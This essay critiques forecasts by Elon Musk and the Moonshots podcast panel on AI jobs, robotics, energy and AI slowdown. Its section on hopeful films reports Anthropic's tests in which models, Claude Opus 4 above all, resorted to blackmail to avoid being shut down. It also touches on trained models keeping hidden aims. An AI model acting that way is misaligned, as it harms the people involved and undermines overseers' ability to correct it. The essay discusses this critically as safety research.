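Musk has since become more definite. In March he said money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". By July he was telling The Economist that this would happen by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). In June Diamandis posted a clip of Musk making the same deflation argument. Fortune (2026) reported on the clip when the SpaceX share sale made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

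Musk told Diamandis and Blundin that he had been quite pessimistic but had "decided to look on the bright side", because it is better for one's quality of life to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. That reasoning may be good advice for living, but it is a poor way to make a forecast.

### Jobs

Musk expects AI to replace office work first, because a computer can already do anything that involves only typing and moving a mouse, whereas physical work has to wait for robots. He said in December 2025 that AI "can do probably half or more of those jobs right now", and that inertia was keeping people employed. He compared office workers to the people once employed as "computers", who filled whole buildings doing sums by hand. One laptop with a spreadsheet now does more than all of them, and nobody would want a person to calculate even one of its cells. He thinks companies run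 entirely by AI will likewise demolish the rest. But a spreadsheet's sums are exact and well specified, whereas much office work consists of finding out what the customer wants.

Whether Musk was right about half of jobs depends on the test. According to Ray Data Co (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent that month on GDPval, where experts compare AI's work with a professional's on set tasks from dozens of occupations. But the best agent scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues had introduced in October 2025. In that test, AI agents attempt real, paid freelance projects, and the score is how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. So AI could do most well-described tasks but almost no complete projects. A job is closer to a long series of projects, so Musk's "right now" was wrong by a wide margin.

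It's much less wrong a year later. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index. The index covers freelance work that people can do remotely, and leaves out meetings, office politics and responsibility for what happens afterwards, so the score doesn't mean that AI can replace 41 per cent of workers.

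American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). This is the share of the workforce that has no job and is looking for one. It doesn't measure what AI could do, or count people who have given up looking or taken worse jobs, but it does show that mass unemployment hasn't arrived. Musk's appeal to inertia fits both figures, but it would fit almost any low unemployment figure, so he would need to say how long the inertia lasts.

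### Robots, medicine, education and energy

Musk predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be a better surgeon than the best humans in three years, and that there would probably be more robot surgeons than human ones by then. He was surer of four years, and said that by five it would be "not even close". He reasoned that AI software, AI chips and the robot's dexterity are each improving exponentially, that the robot's usefulness is the product of the three, and that robots will eventually build more robots. Diamandis added that every robot would share the experience of all the others. Everyone would then have better medical care than the president gets today. When Diamandis asked whether people should stop going to medical school, Musk said yes and called it "pointless".

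Because the factors multiply, slow improvement in hands would limit the result even if the software were excellent. Musk's favourite comparison was laser eye surgery, where nobody would want a doctor with a hand-held laser. But that machine performs one short procedure on the eye, with a surgeon in charge. A robot that performs abdominal surgery needs clinical trials, regulatory approval and someone who can be held legally liable. When Blundin asked who would get the first 10,000 robots, Musk answered only that people underestimate how many there will be. In March he expected high-volume production around the summer of 2027, which leaves about eighteen months to meet the three-year date. A student who gave up medicine on his advice would be taking a large risk.

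On longevity, Diamandis cited a prediction by Dario Amodei that human lifespan could double within ten years. Musk wasn't sure about doubling but expected a significant increase. He considers ageing an "extremely solvable problem" because nobody has an old left arm and a young right one, which he takes to mean that a single clock synchronises ageing across the body. But organs in the same person can age at different rates, and parts could wear out together without a clock. When Diamandis offered him scans at Fountain Life in March, Musk reasonably asked, "what do you do with that?"

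Musk wants to give every child a personal AI tutor, starting with his chatbot Grok in El Salvador. The tutor would be endlessly patient and could make lessons more interesting, but he conceded that it "can't make you want to learn". Many teachers would say that motivating students is most of their job. Musk sees little reason to attend college now except to socialize.

Musk made his most detailed calculations about energy. American power stations can produce about 1.1 terawatts at their peak, while average use is about half a terawatt. He concluded that batteries charged at night and discharged during the day could double the country's yearly output without any new power stations. However, the plants would need fuel and maintenance to run at full capacity all year, and the batteries would cost a great deal.

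Musk also wants to put data centres in orbit. Launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts a tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of solar-powered computing and take about one Starship launch an hour. The arithmetic is right, but when Blundin asked for even a rough timeline, Musk said only that the number of flights was small by aircraft standards. In March he declined to give a timeline because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares.

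### How the dated forecasts have done

| Forecast | Who and when | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Wissner-Gross, December 2025 | 2026 | Met |
| AI passes 40% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Wissner-Gross, December 2025 | 2026 | Met; the score reached 97.6% |
| Grok 5 comes out | Musk, December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Missed |
| Grok catches up with its rivals on coding | Musk, March 2026 | Mid-2026 | Probably missed |
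| AGI | Musk, December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not quite due; depends on the definition |
| Humanoid robots enter homes | Diamandis, December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not quite due |
| AI improves itself with no human involved | Musk, March 2026 | End of 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Optimus outperforms the best surgeons | Musk, December 2025 | About the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Human-level AI | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | Not yet due |
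| AI exceeds all humans combined | Musk, December 2025 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Retirement savings stop mattering | Musk, December 2025 | 2035 to 2045 | Not yet due |
| The economy grows tenfold | Musk, March 2026 | 2036 | Not yet due |

Wissner-Gross has done best. In the holiday predictions episode of December 2025, he said that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. He named the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis as the most likely. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents showed that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite values. In November AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis.

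His benchmark forecast was far too cautious. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics test. According to a machine summary from Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, Wissner-Gross had earlier declared that "math is cooked" when AI could solve 38 per cent of a set of research-level problems, a claim that was only slightly premature.

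These forecasts were good because each named a year and either a problem or a score. Others from the same holiday episode were too vague to check. Ismail said that "digital transformation" was dead, and Blundin expected an unknown acronym to produce young billionaires. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about surgery or household robots, because an AI doing mathematics needs no hands and can practise on millions of problems with a computer checking its answers.

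After the December interview, Blundin told the panel that Musk "would know better than anyone on the planet" how fast things were moving. Yet Musk was wrong about when his own company would release Grok 5, even though he was forecasting only three months ahead. It was still unreleased in November. That month, International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* that he rated his forthcoming model below Claude Opus 5.5. He was speaking of the models in general, so Grok might have caught up on coding in the summer and fallen behind again, but this seems unlikely.

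His forecast of AGI in 2026 has less than four weeks left. AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so anyone who judges AGI by the hardest intellectual work can say that he was right. But even the best-scoring AI on the Remote Labor Index falls short of a professional on more than half of ordinary freelance projects. Wissner-Gross used Bostrom's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do any intellectual task a person can, and current AI does not meet it.

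## 2026: whether AI can be made safe or slowed down

In the Austin interview with Musk, Blundin said AI was "coming at the exact same time no matter what" and that nobody was thinking of slowing it down on purpose. Diamandis called a slowdown impossible, and Blundin agreed. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Musk said he had recommended a slowdown for years before deciding it was "pointless" to do so. He said he couldn't stop AI, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and as a participant he could at least try to steer it.

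Diamandis gave China as the reason, and Musk added America's national debt. Interest on the debt costs more than the armed forces, and he thought the country would go bankrupt without the extra output from AI and robots. But this is mostly an argument for using AI, and a pause on training more powerful models would still let companies use the ones they already have.

### What the race argument assumes

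*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) presents a method for breaking down arguments like this one. Several language models analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and divided each speaker's reasoning into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated, and 76 per cent of conclusions rested on at least one of these. Applying the method by hand to the Austin exchange yields five premises, two of which the speakers stated.

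| Premise | Kind | Stated in the interview? |
|---|---|---|
| China will carry on whatever America does | Forecast | Yes, by Diamandis |
| American restraint would not slow China | Causal | No |
| Neither country could check that the other was keeping a deal | Factual | No |
| Someone who takes part can steer AI | Causal | Yes, by Musk |
| Falling behind China is worse than the added danger of haste | Value | No |

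Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the second premise. He founded the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo's median forecast is now 2029, so his timeline is nearly as short as the panel's. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. Rodriguez and Cox report that he wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

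This argument may be getting weaker. In July the programme released *Urgent Update- AI Sputnik Moment* (2026), an episode about the Chinese model Kimi K3. Mostaque has since said that K3 is better than OpenAI's models at web design. A lead in web design suggests that Chinese companies are no longer only copying, though it doesn't show that they could keep up the pace alone.

Verification matters most, because a deal is of little use if nobody can check it. Kokotajlo wants engineers to build and test the equipment now, including devices that verify compliance, kits that restrict existing chips to running finished models, and auditing tools that protect company secrets. He also proposes limits on how companies use their computing power, for instance 80 per cent for serving customers and 20 per cent for research. The hosts are partly right, because a treaty signed tomorrow would be hard to police,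 but "impossible" is much too strong for an engineering problem that few people have worked on.

Matuschak's notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, record her complaint that people bring enormous ambition to building AI and very little to slowing it. The Austin interview fits that description well. Musk wanted data centres in orbit and discussed turning Mercury into satellites, but he took only a few sentences to give up on a slowdown.

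Diamandis said AI had no "velocity knob" and no off switch. Later in the same conversation, Blundin called TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, "a bottleneck on all of humanity". Musk said electricity and cooling would limit AI for at least two years, and that connecting a data centre to power lines that pass it takes a year. A government that wanted to slow AI could start by restricting chips and power.

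Musk's forecasts about China also conflict with the race argument. He expected China to reach three times America's electricity output in 2026, to solve its chip problems, and eventually to "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute". If so, America can't win by racing, and it would do better to negotiate while it is still ahead. The technology critic Tristan Harris rejects the race altogether. "In the race between the US and China, AI will win," he said on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense. He thinks countries should compete over who governs the technology best.

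On steering AI, Musk agreed with Diamandis that he had once imagined OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that his newer company, xAI, probably plays that role now. Each company added another competitor to the field. Blundin contradicted his own earlier point by saying that AI is "not a force of nature" and that the people in charge can direct it towards any outcome. If they have that much control, they should also have some control over how fast it develops.

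### Truth, curiosity and beauty

Musk plans to steer AI by giving it three values. He argued that truth will keep it sane, curiosity will make it look after humanity because people are "more interesting than a bunch of rocks", and a sense of beauty will make the future great. He said an AI that cares about all three "will care about us".

Musk explained the first with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, the crew's controllers had ordered HAL to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from learning about it, so HAL planned to satisfy both orders by delivering the astronauts dead. Musk's lesson was never to force an AI to lie. The rule is sensible, and the story illustrates the real danger that a machine can follow instructions faithfully and still kill people. Blundin objected that AI "doesn't care about logic quite as much as that implies."

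But honesty about facts doesn't give an AI any particular aims. A system could know exactly how much people suffer and be indifferent to it.

Curiosity is a worse protection. By Musk's own reasoning, an AI could find humanity interesting and still let people suffer. He said he would like a miniature woolly mammoth as a pet, and admired how people had turned wolves into "a little plush toy dog". He also liked the idea of an island of dinosaurs, even if one occasionally ate a visitor. All these animals would interest their owners, but none would be free. He also thought that if the universe is a simulation, its makers would keep only interesting simulations, and terrible things could still happen inside them, much as an audience eats popcorn while watching soldiers die in a film about the First World War.

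Beauty leaves open whose taste would count. A very tidy planet with few people on it might appeal to somebody.

Even if the three values were the right ones, engineers would have to instil them and check that they had succeeded. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks nobody can do this yet. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared training AI to human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people invented contraception. Training may likewise reward an AI for appearing curious and honest while leaving it with aims that nobody chose.

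Musk also expects AIs to compete as living things do. He thinks the speed of light rules out a single dominant mind, because signals take too long to travel between distant computers. Such competition would favor AIs that are good at surviving, and a love of beauty might be a handicap. When Diamandis asked whether American and Chinese superintelligences could coexist, Musk acknowledged that there might be "some Darwinian element to it" and suggested looking on the bright side.

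The hosts suggested other values, but neither asked Musk how he would put his three into a machine or tell whether they were there. Diamandis mentioned Ilya Sutskever's idea of programming in respect for all sentient life. He then raised a proposal from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to give AI maternal instincts, because a mother is a rare case of a more intelligent being giving way to a less intelligent one. Blundin found this "a little scary".

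### Hopeful films as a safety measure

Diamandis's own contribution is the Future Vision XPRIZE, the contest for short films about a future worth living in. One argument for such films is that AI learns from what people write, including a great many stories about murderous machines, and may copy the villains. In Austin, Diamandis complained that Hollywood had shown people "killer AIs and rogue robots", but he was worried there about frightening audiences, not about what AI might learn.

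Anthropic's blackmail tests are the best-known example of AI behaving like a film villain. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), the company gave 16 models from several developers access to email at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately closed off gentler ways for the model to achieve its goals, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The experiment measured how readily models turn to blackmail and wasn't designed to find out where they had learned it.

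In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues directly tested how training text influences a model's behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied how much of the text described AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

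So the premise has support, at least for small models answering questions about what they would do. The prize is still an odd way to act on it. Tice and colleagues used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, which a developer can generate cheaply, whereas a few three-minute films would have little effect among everything else a model learns from. The films could have more effect by changing what people want from AI.

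### The companies ask for a slowdown

By the summer, the heads of the leading companies were publicly discussing a slowdown, which Diamandis and Blundin had called impossible. In Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, Sam Altman called for an international body that could coordinate AI development, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone.

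There were reasons to doubt the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) pointed out that in February Anthropic had softened its own commitment to pause, and reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom. Another investor thought the warnings were credible.

Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. He told CBS News that exponential progress was a "warning sign".

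Musk and Altman both backed him, according to KNST AM 790's *Musk, Altman, And Amodei Agree On Need To Pace AI* (2026). Eight months earlier, Musk had called such advice pointless. The companies are in the prisoner's dilemma that Gawdat described in 2023, so it was reasonable for Musk to change his mind once his rivals said they were willing to slow down too. A less flattering explanation is that xAI was behind, and a company that is behind gains most when everybody slows down.

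Ben Goertzel, a long-standing AGI researcher, was scornful of Amodei's appeal. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), he called it "dubious" and, as the title suggests, thought it was bound to fail. He also rejected Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He reported that Hassabis supported Amodei's essay more cautiously than the others did, and that the White House pushed back.

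In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual definition of AGI, which Wissner-Gross thinks arrived long ago. If he is right, the bill would ban products already on sale.

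### The panel's positions

The programme covered the subject at length. Its notes list OpenAI's pause in frontier training for episode 282, recorded on 20 August, and Altman's changing views for episode 283. Episode 286 covered the debate over banning superintelligence. Episode 288, "Should we slow down AI progress?", ran for 2 hours 44 minutes with all four regulars and Mostaque. They recorded it on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, so they were responding to the earlier warnings. The four regulars returned to the question on 16 September in episode 291. The notes list the speakers and subjects but not who argued for what, so the positions of Ismail and Wissner-Gross on a slowdown are unclear.

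Blundin's last clear statement is from January, when he said governments couldn't keep up with AI without AI's help. He wanted the leading AI systems to work on how to govern the change, and suggested that xAI devote 10 per cent of its computing power to governance and universal high income. His approach would make people depend on AI's advice about AI before anyone has shown that the advice is trustworthy.

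Diamandis had become more urgent by the end of the year. On 30 November he wrote in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026) that the next 18 months would "likely define the decade and the century ahead". He proposed ten steps and asked companies and governments to enable containment, improve alignment and "quell the pandemic of fear". Containing AI isn't the same as slowing it, but the request was a change from January, when he had spoken as if AI would simply arrive.

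He still treats fear as a problem on the same level as the other two. He argues that fear floods the brain with stress chemicals and makes people think badly, and fear did lead to violence in 2026. In the transcript of episode 248, Moonshots (2026), a speaker reports that a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. But calming people down doesn't make AI safer, and it could remove the political pressure for containment. An unnamed speaker in the same episode said that people who don't want AI should let others have the benefits. That would be a good answer if AI affected only its users, but someone who avoids AI completely would still be exposed to a pandemic that somebody else designed with it.

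Diamandis gave one reason for his confidence on another podcast, Into the Impossible, in the episode *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*. He argued that AI will bring wisdom as well as intelligence because it can simulate countless outcomes. Simulations could help people foresee consequences, but they don't settle which consequences are good, and two governments with the same forecast may want opposite things.

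Mostaque has given the fullest account of his views, also on Keating's podcast, Into the Impossible. In the episode *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, Keating asked him to choose between two hypothetical buttons, one that would permanently pause all frontier training and one that would release every frontier model to the public. Mostaque said he would "definitely" choose the pause. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50 per cent, "a coin toss".

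Mostaque had signed the 2023 pause letter and would evidently still like a pause, but he no longer sees how anyone could arrange one. People once discussed stopping any training run that used more than 10^27 calculations. Mostaque said that today's leading models fall below that line, because developers now get far more ability from the same computing power. An inspector who counted only the largest training runs would miss dangerous models. This is a better objection to a slowdown than anything in the Austin interview, because it explains how an agreement could fail even if every country kept to it. It also suggests that waiting will make an agreement harder.

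Mostaque therefore favours defence. He said Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had used the Chinese model GLM to defend itself against an OpenAI model, because American companies had restricted what their best systems could do in computer security. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, asked how it could help to "give every psychopath access" to such a weapon. Mostaque largely agreed but said the technology was coming anyway.

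### Whether the programme put the case for danger fairly

Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk in the Fridman interviews, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimists' arguments with pessimists', the conclusions contradicted each other 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for arguments about jobs. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yampolskiy and the optimist Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects defences to develop alongside attacks, as spam filters did. Yampolskiy compares controlling AI permanently to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century.

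The study did not assess whether any argument was sound, and the language models had to guess at unstated premises, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. It is still useful for seeing what the Austin interview left out. In that interview, the danger was mostly discussed as a question of whether the future would resemble *Star Trek* or *The Terminator*. Musk began his explanation of universal high income by "assuming we're in a benign scenario", an assumption Yampolskiy disputes.

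Soares argues that an AI that cares nothing for people and uses the world's resources for its own ends will tend to kill them "as a side effect", even if it bears them no malice. Musk's account of HAL came close to this, since HAL bears the astronauts no ill will, but he drew only the lesson about lying. Nobody in the interview asked whether a failure would be recoverable or mentioned Musk's own estimate of the risk, which Mostaque gives as 15 to 20 per cent and compares to Russian roulette.

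Mostaque can make the pessimists' case. He told Keating, "You don't get to restart," which is Yampolskiy's point about recovery. He is a panelist who accepts the worst forecast, would stop if he could, and is building AI anyway. Diamandis's remedies for fear are of little use to him, because he is already cheerful and still thinks the odds are even.
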